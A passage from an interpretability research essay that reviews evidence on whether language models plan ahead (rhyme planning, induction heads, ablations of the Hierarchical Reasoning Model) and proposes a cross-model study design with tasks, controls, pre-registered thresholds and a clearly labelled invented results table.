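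No one has compared rhyme planning across training seeds. Each model in the rhyme studies comes from one training run. If Google trained Gemma-3-27B again from a different seed, the planning site might move to another layer or not appear at all. Its absence is a real possibility because, in Li, Guo and Andreas's experiments, changing only the order of the training data could lead a model to learn a different algorithm for the same state-tracking task.

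### Induction heads as a finding that held up

Some mechanisms recur across models, and induction heads are the best example. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and removed attention heads more than 50,000 times to see what each contributed. They identified induction heads by testing whether each head copied correctly from a repeated random sequence. Using a random sequence ensures that correct copying doesn't depend on familiar phrases. Anyone can run the same test on any transformer.

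Such heads appeared in models of every size with at least two layers. They formed within a narrow window of training, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During the same window, the models gained most of their ability to benefit from a longer context, which Olsson and colleagues measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different point in training, the improvement shifted with them.

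Later work supports the finding that the heads exist and copy repeated sequences. Park, Gibson, Rohweder and their respective colleagues all found induction heads in models they had trained themselves. Rai and colleagues found that continuing a repeated sequence was the only task whose circuits always transferred. They transferred in both directions for all nine pairs of variants, three in each model.

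Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads account for most of what large models learn from their context, but this claim has held up less well. Their evidence was strong and causal only in small attention-only models. For large models it was mainly correlational, as they said at the time, and Trott notes that researchers still disagree about how directly the heads are involved. Researchers can therefore find a mechanism in nearly every model and still disagree about how much it matters.

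Trott suggests that induction heads generalise because what they do is so close to the training objective. Text repeats itself constantly, so a model that can copy repetitions predicts better almost everywhere. Planning rhymes helps prediction less, because few training documents contain verse and a model can rhyme decently by attending back to the rhyme word when the line is about to end. One would therefore expect planning sites to vary more between models than induction heads do, which fits the conflicting findings on rhyme.

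### What deserves the credit

Even a result that holds up can have the wrong explanation attached to it. A recent example concerns a model with two timescales built into its design. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, introduced a small network, HRM, for solving puzzles. It has a fast module with state z_L and a slow module with state z_H. Given a puzzle x, the fast module updates at every step,

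z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x),

while the slow module updates only once every T steps,

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L).

HRM reads its answer from the slow module's state. Wang and colleagues described this module as handling abstract planning and the fast one as handling detailed computation, and compared the two-module design to the brain. HRM is trained on puzzles and their solutions and fills in a whole grid at once. It isn't a next-token predictor, so its results can't support or refute the claim about such models.

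With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues listed lower scores for some much larger language models and presented HRM's score as support for its hierarchical design.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then tested both the score and the explanation in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025). HRM scored 32% on non-public puzzles, which ARC Prize called impressive for such a small model. ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer that had the same number of parameters, and left the rest of the training procedure unchanged. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. When the procedure allowed only one pass, the two models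 performed about equally.

Most of the benefit came from an outer loop that the original paper had emphasized less. After each pass, the loop feeds the result back into the network to refine the answer. Allowing one refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. The loop mattered mainly during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on a single pass than a network trained with only one.

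*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) summarises the ablation in two comparisons. Training over repeated passes raised accuracy from 19% to 39%, while replacing a matched transformer with HRM's recursion between fast and slow modules raised it from 35.7% to 39.0%. HRM also used more computation than the transformer, which may account for some of the second gain. The two timescales therefore added a few points at most on this benchmark.

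Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. They removed the slow module and doubled the layers in the fast one, keeping the total at eight. This version performed as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

The labels "planner" and "worker" are also in question, because two accounts of how HRM works do not require a module that plans. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that the slow state is the network's current answer in encoded form, and that the fast state holds intermediate work that improves it. According to *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), HRM tends to settle on the first stable state it reaches, even if that state encodes a wrong solution.

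But on another task, the slow state seems to matter. Jolicoeur-Martineau built a simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, in which one network updates both states. It solved 87.4% of a set of very hard sudokus, compared with 55.0% for HRM. When Jolicoeur-Martineau merged the two states into one, accuracy fell to 71.9%. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, attribute the drop to overfitting. In their runs, a plain single-state version solved more than 99% of its training puzzles but only 52.5% to 57.4% of new ones.

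They then built a single-state model that keeps a range of timescales. Each component of its state is a running average of the network's outputs,

s ← (1 − a)s + a·f,

where f is the latest output and a differs between components. With a = 1, a component holds only the latest output, while with a = 1/49 it averages over dozens of steps. The model reads its answer only from the slower half. On the same sudokus, with equal parameters and computation, it did 3.8 points better than the two-state model. Separate fast and slow states are therefore unnecessary there, but a slowly changing state may still help by preventing the network from memorising its training puzzles. That is a different benefit from abstract planning, and the ablation on ARC-AGI alone would not have revealed it.

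No one has yet tested rhyme planning this way. Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B differ in architecture, training text and later training, so comparing them can't show which difference produces a planning site. To show that the training objective is responsible, researchers would need two models that differ only in their objective. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary and myopic training in this way, but they did not test for planned rhymes.

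## A study across models and tasks that could support a general claim

No study has varied the model, the task and the available evidence together. The design below does so with methods that researchers have used separately. It is a proposal, and its numerical thresholds are judgement calls.

For each model, the study measures whether distant evidence changes the output, how the model combines that evidence with nearby cues, and whether it prepares for later words. The study reports these results separately because a model could pass one test and fail the others.

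### Models, seeds and a second architecture

The main sample is ten open-weight transformers, a small one and a large one from each of five families. The weights must be open because researchers need access to a model's activations to patch them. Five families give more independent evidence than ten models from one developer would. With two sizes per family, researchers can compare small and large models that have roughly the same training text and design.

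Gemma-3-27B should not count towards the ten, because researchers already know that it has a planning site for rhyme. It is more useful as a positive control. If the tests don't detect that site at the line break, something is wrong with the tests.

Ten finished models can't show how much of a result is due to luck in training, so the study also trains one small model five times, changing only the random seed. Five runs can reveal that a result varies between seeds, but they are too few to establish how often the result occurs. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) also uses five seeds and warns that they give limited support for statistical inference. Researchers could avoid some of the training by using the nine public Pythia seeds that Trott analysed. Models this small would probably rhyme too badly to be useful for studying verse, so the repeated runs are mainly for the artificial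 source described below.

The researchers also train a state-space model of the same size on the same text, again with five seeds, to test whether transformers are special. A state-space model relies only on its running state, so it can't go back to an early clue. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) suggests that this could affect which strategy the model learns. It analyses a simplified version of Mamba, a well-known state-space model, on a task that memorisation solves only partly and learning from the context solves fully. Gating is how the model controls what its running state keeps. The model soon learned to use the context when gating was weak at the start of training, but relied on memorisation for a while first when it was strong. Strong gating may still help with long contexts.

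The study tests four more models only after the analysis of the main sample is finished. Two come from a sixth model family. Ideally, the other two are released after the protocol is public, so that nobody can have tuned the tests to them.

### Six tasks at three distances

Each task would require a model to prepare a word or two, a line, or a paragraph ahead. Each distance has two tasks, because results from a single task could reflect its peculiarities rather than the distance.

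| Distance | What the model writes | Distant evidence | Nearby cue against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase | A person's job, after "a" or "an" | Clues that the person is an accountant | A last detail that suits a baker |
| Phrase | The number of dogs left, after "is" or "are" | Witnesses who saw only one dog stay | A plural noun just before the verb |
| Line | The end of a line of verse | Earlier lines that end in "-ing" | Wording that suggests "light" |
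| Line | A Python line that sorts a list | Examples sorted by their second element | A neighbouring line that sorts by the first |
| Paragraph | The end of a mystery, naming the thief | Clues against the gardener | A suspicious remark about the cook |
| Paragraph | The verdict at the end of a hotel review | Complaints about the hotel | A compliment in the latest sentence |

Each task needs several wordings, since Rai and colleagues found that a circuit for one version of a task often fails on another. They also propose grouping examples by which connections in the model mattered most, then looking for a circuit in each group. Here, this grouping would show whether a model processes the couplets, for example, as one task or several.

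### Varying the evidence at a fixed length

Each prompt has four slots for clues near its beginning. The researchers put clues in zero to four of these slots and fill the rest with neutral sentences of the same length. This keeps prompts with more clues from being longer, since length might itself affect the output. The text after the fourth slot is at least 32 tokens long and is the same however many clues there are, so a predictor that reads only that text must give the same answer every time.

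The researchers test four levels of strength for the nearby cue, each with every number of clues. With 100 prompts per task, the ten models require 120,000 runs in total, which take little compute because most produce only one token.

Nobody can calculate the ideal answer for natural text, so the study includes the artificial source introduced earlier, in which a coin toss selects source A or B and a cue helps predict the next token. To keep the length fixed, both sources now emit a blank token half the time. A blank is equally likely under A and B, so it doesn't change the odds between them. There are five pairs of cue tokens, each with its own accuracy. The small models train on these sequences. The pretrained models first receive about 10,000 tokens of examples, roughly the point at which prediction error levelled off for Balcells and colleagues.

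If the history favours 1 and the cue favours 0, the Bayesian answer flips at these points:

| Accuracy of the cue | Its weight in log-odds | Net 1s needed to flip the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 2 |
| 65% | 0.62 | 3 |
| 68% | 0.75 | 4 |
| 75% | 1.10 | Never flips |

A gate that switched to the history after a fixed amount of evidence would flip at the same point in every row. But a gate that also used the cue's accuracy could flip exactly where Bayes' rule does, so the flip point alone can't rule out a gate.

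A better test is to reverse the cue and leave everything else unchanged. With a 60% cue, a single weighing computation changes its log-odds by 0.81, regardless of how much history there is. A gate changes them by 0.81 while it follows the cue, and by zero once it follows the history. If a model averaged the two strategies' probabilities equally, the change would be about 0.4 throughout. A trained model could easily miss these exact values, so agreement would be informative. *Learning Source Structure* used Bayes' rule in the same way. For example, it calculated in advance that changing two parts of a source should increase a predictor's loss by 0.345 bits per token compared with changing neither, and measured an increase of 0.350 bits in a transformer.

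### Predicting the combined effect in natural text

In the six natural tasks, the researchers first measure each kind of evidence alone. Let L be the log-odds of one answer over its rival. If the model weighs independent pieces of evidence, then

L(both) = L(distant only) + L(cue only) − L(neither).

Suppose a model assigns "accountant" and "baker" equal probability without any evidence. The clues alone raise the log-odds of "accountant" to 1.5, and the nearby detail alone lowers them to −1.0. If the model weighs both, the log-odds should be 0.5, a probability of 62%. A gate would give 82% or 27%, depending on which evidence it uses.

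*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) tested a similar idea in six models that handle both text and images. It gave each model two slightly conflicting cues to the same quantity, estimated each cue's reliability from the model's errors when it had only that cue, and calculated the weights an ideal observer would use. In all six models, the weight on the image rose with the ideal weight.

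The sum is correct only if the cues are independent given the answer, an assumption that *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) makes explicit for text and images. If an early clue and the nearby detail both mention flour, the sum would count the flour twice, while an ideal reader would count it once. The prompts should avoid such overlaps, and the artificial source shows how well the test works without them.

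All these comparisons use log-odds because a sudden change in probability is not evidence of a gate. Bigelow and colleagues found that steadily accumulating evidence can also produce such a change. Averaging over prompts can hide a real gate, because prompts with different thresholds together produce a smooth curve. The researchers therefore need to fit the rival accounts to each prompt separately.

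### What each account predicts

| Account | More distant evidence | Reversing the nearby cue | Removing one strategy's components | Patching the site of a possible plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local predictor | No change | Same effect at every amount of evidence | No distant strategy to remove | No change |
| Single weighing computation | Log-odds shift gradually, and the answer flips where Bayes' rule predicts | Same effect at every amount of evidence | Usually harms the use of both kinds of evidence | May change the ending, but not the words before it |
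| Gate | An abrupt shift | Full effect before the shift, none after it | Leaves the other strategy intact | May change the ending, but not the words before it |
| Plan | Gradual or abrupt | Constant or changing | Depends on how the model chose the plan | Changes the ending and the words that lead to it |

A model that plans could use either weighing or a gate to choose what to plan for, so the last column gives a separate verdict.

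The removal column alone can't identify a gate either, because removing one of two components that simply add their contributions would also leave the other intact. A circuit's faithfulness is also not enough to identify a gate, because the single circuit that Rai and colleagues found for a mixture of addition and entity binding combined two mechanisms.

Researchers who claim that a model has a gate should also find an activation that selects the strategy. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows what such evidence might look like, describing a "gate" direction in Qwen3 models that affects how they use labelled examples in a prompt. When the same labels recurred, removing the direction at double strength lowered the paper's output measure by 1.7 to 3.0 natural-log units in four model sizes, while the random control raised it by 0.2. When each label appeared only once, adding the direction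 to the smallest model raised the measure by 1.75. These results come from 30 prompts per test and one model family, so the direction is a candidate gate that still needs testing elsewhere.

### Patching the site of a plan

For the planning test, the prompt stops where a plan might form, such as a line break or paragraph break, and the model writes everything up to the ending. Jacopin's earlier prompts stopped just before the rhyme word. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin also let four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters write the whole line. In one set of samples, injecting a rhyme feature at the line break made the injected word the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end did not change. A test that only checked whether the word appeared would have counted these cases as successes.

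The researchers patch the site by replacing its whole activation with one from a matched prompt that leads to a different ending. They check whether the ending changes and whether the words before it suit the new ending. To test the second, they cut one, three or five words off the end of patched and unpatched lines, hide the earlier text, and have the unpatched model complete them. If it reaches the new ending more often from the patched lines, the patch changed how the model prepared for that ending. Unlike the one-word cut in *What's the plan?*, the longer cuts show how early the preparation starts.

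Passages with three or five missing words only make sense for lines and paragraphs. For the phrase tasks, the test is whether the patch changes "a" to "an", or "are" to "is", before the model writes the noun or number. Hanna and Ameisen's test with frozen features can then show whether the patch acted on the short word directly.

### Controls

A positive result in any of these tests could have a dull explanation, and each control rules out one of them.

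The control for probes on verse is their accuracy on ordinary text the same number of tokens ahead. In Ma and Rui's study, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, and the probes predicted it far better than ordinary text eight tokens ahead. The paragraph tasks need a stricter control, a predictor trained on the preceding text like the one Jung and colleagues used.

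A probe that beats shuffled labels may still be detecting structure that training did not produce. X trained small transformers on a source with four hidden states, sorted their activations into four groups, and used these groups to estimate how the source moves between states. In the easiest setting, the error was 0.114 for the trained model, 0.379 for shuffled labels, and 0.120 for an untrained transformer. Beating shuffled labels was therefore not good evidence that training had produced a map of the states. The trained model did clearly better than the untrained one only in a harder setting, with an error of 0.221 against 0.271. The study should compare its probes with both shuffled labels and untrained models, including the probes for which source is active in the A-or-B sequences.

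Random features serve the same purpose for steering. The random features Jacopin injected also had their largest effect at the last token of the prompt, so the position of the peak was weak evidence about rhyme. The size of the effect was more informative, because in Gemma 2 2B a random feature raised the probability of its own word to at most 0.0000036, while the chosen rhyme feature reached 0.48.

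Models also need to be comparable in ability, since a model that rarely rhymes provides little evidence about how it plans rhymes. The researchers compare pairs of models that are within five percentage points of each other in accuracy on a task, and also report the results for all models. Models with equal accuracy may still use different strategies. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models on estimating quantities such as lengths and distances, and found that GPT-5 Mini was perfect with text but combined text and images inefficiently.

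### Rules fixed in advance

These experiments involve many choices that can change the result. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied rhyme features by seven, a setting they found by manual search. *What's the plan?* kept the layer and position where steering worked best. In Jacopin's study, the best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25, and replacing one injected feature increased the effect from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. Such choices are acceptable in exploratory work, but if researchers make them separately for each model and on the same prompts that produce the results, they can find an effect nearly anywhere.

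The researchers therefore make all these choices on separate development prompts and publish the full protocol before the main runs. These thresholds seem reasonable:

- Distant evidence counts as used if four clues shift the log-odds by at least 0.5 compared with none, which multiplies the odds by about 1.6.
- The weighing account passes if it predicts the combined effects on new prompts better than the local and gate accounts do.
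- A gate requires the effect of reversing the cue to fall by at least 80% from one amount of evidence to the next. Removing either strategy must also eliminate at least 80% of its own benefit and at most 15% of the other's, and an activation must select between them.
- A plan requires the patch to produce the new ending in at least 20% more samples than a control patch does. The words before it must also lead to that ending at least 10 percentage points more often than in unpatched lines.

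The 80% and 15% thresholds are attainable, because the two mechanisms that Yan and colleagues found in a small transformer would have met them. For planning, the thresholds apply to what the model writes, because ratios of probabilities can exaggerate tiny effects. In one case Jacopin reports, steering made a word 157 times as likely, but its probability was still only 0.0000045.

Negative results should also be judged by how small an effect the experiment could have detected. When Jacopin patched the whole activation at the line break, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 at baseline. The experiment could have detected an effect of about 1.4%, so it is fairly strong evidence that these small models don't use the line break. A similar result from 20 lines would be weak evidence, because a sample that small could miss a much larger effect.

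The study has to report every model and every undecided case. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reached a verdict on 24 of its 60 programming problems and found planning in 13 of those 24, or 54%. The share across all 60 would be 22% if none of the other 36 involved planning, and 82% if all of them did.

### How precise the answer would be

The analysis treats models and tasks as random factors, or samples from larger populations, so its margin of error covers models and tasks that the researchers did not test. Prompts that share material have to stay together in the calculation. For example, Ma and Rui used the same five prompt pairs at every layer, so they resampled whole pairs to obtain their intervals.

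With the variance formula and the illustrative deviations used earlier, one model and one task give a standard error of 0.27. Ten models, six tasks and 100 prompts for each combination bring it down to 0.09:

0.04/10 + 0.0225/6 + 0.01/60 + 0.25/6,000 ≈ 0.0080, and √0.0080 ≈ 0.09.

More prompts would still hardly help, while doubling the number of models or tasks would reduce the error to about 0.08. If half of the variance between models is variance between model families, the error rises to 0.10. A 95% interval would then extend about 0.2 in either direction, which is narrow enough to tell a common effect from a rare one but too wide to rank models.

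### An invented result and what it would license

Suppose the study produced the following results, which are made up. Each number is how many models, out of ten, met the threshold on both tasks at that distance.

| Test | Phrase | Line | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant evidence shifts the answer | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Weighing predicts the combined effect | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| All criteria for a gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
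| Patching the site changes the ending | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| The words before it suit the new ending | 9 | 2 | 0 |

If the four held-back models also gave the same pattern, the table would support the claim that most open transformers like those tested weigh distant evidence together with nearby cues and prepare for a word one or two words away, but that preparing a whole line is not general.

"Most" is justified because nine successes in ten put the lower 95% bound on the share of such models at 61%, or somewhat less after allowing for model families. Two successes in ten are compatible with any share from 3% to 56%, so the sentence does not say that few models prepare a line. Finding no gates in a sample of ten doesn't rule them out, because up to about a quarter of models could still have one.

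This result would not support the claim that next-token predictors reason hierarchically across timescales. The models would combine evidence from different distances, but a plan would govern their choice of words only within a phrase. To support the general claim, the last row would need to be something like 9, 9, 9, and the held-back models would need to show the same pattern.

If all five seeds of the state-space model passed the weighing test on the artificial source, weighing on that source would not depend on the transformer architecture, but the result would not be evidence about planning in verse. If only three of the five transformer seeds passed, the researchers would have to conclude that the training recipe doesn't determine the mechanism, and that any of the ten pretrained models might have turned out differently with another seed.

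### Obstacles

Outside researchers can't patch Claude's activations, although it is the best-known case, because its weights are closed. They could still run the tests that need only prompts, using token probabilities if the developer's interface reports them or estimating them from repeated samples at greater expense. With those tests they could detect the use of distant evidence and check whether weighing predicts the combined effect, but they couldn't find a plan. Developers could run the interventions themselves, following a published protocol, and release the results.

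The models also share much of their training data. If nine of ten models prepare for the article before "accountant", the cause may be the web text they were all trained on rather than next-token prediction itself. Including a model family with public training data would help, because researchers could check what it was trained on. New prompts are also necessary, because the carrot couplet has appeared in several papers since 2025 and both of its lines may be in a recent model's training data.

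Feature dictionaries, such as the cross-layer transcoder used on Claude, take a lot of compute to train. According to *What's the plan?*, training one for a single modest-sized model takes days on a high-end graphics processor. Results also depend on the dictionary. Jacopin steered Qwen3-0.6B towards the same group of rhymes with features from two dictionaries, and the target word reached a probability of 0.0091 with one and 0.0000015 with the other, a 6,000-fold difference. The main comparison therefore relies on patching, which needs no dictionary, and uses features only in the few models that have two independent dictionaries.

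Interventions can also push activations outside the model's normal range, and the output may then reflect that disruption. X notes this risk for patches that use the average of many activations, because the average may fall where real activations rarely occur. Swapping in an activation from another real sequence reduces the risk, and a swap between two sequences in the same state shows how much the replacement itself changes the output. In the easiest setting, same-state swaps changed the output by an average KL divergence of 0.009, compared with 0.236 for swaps between different states.

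However, a real activation also carries other information about the text it came from. A patch taken from a couplet about the sea may transfer the topic as well as the rhyme, and the topic alone could change the words before the ending. In verse, matched pairs of prompts that differ in one word limit this problem. Such pairs are much harder to write for a mystery or a hotel review, where the evidence is spread over several sentences.
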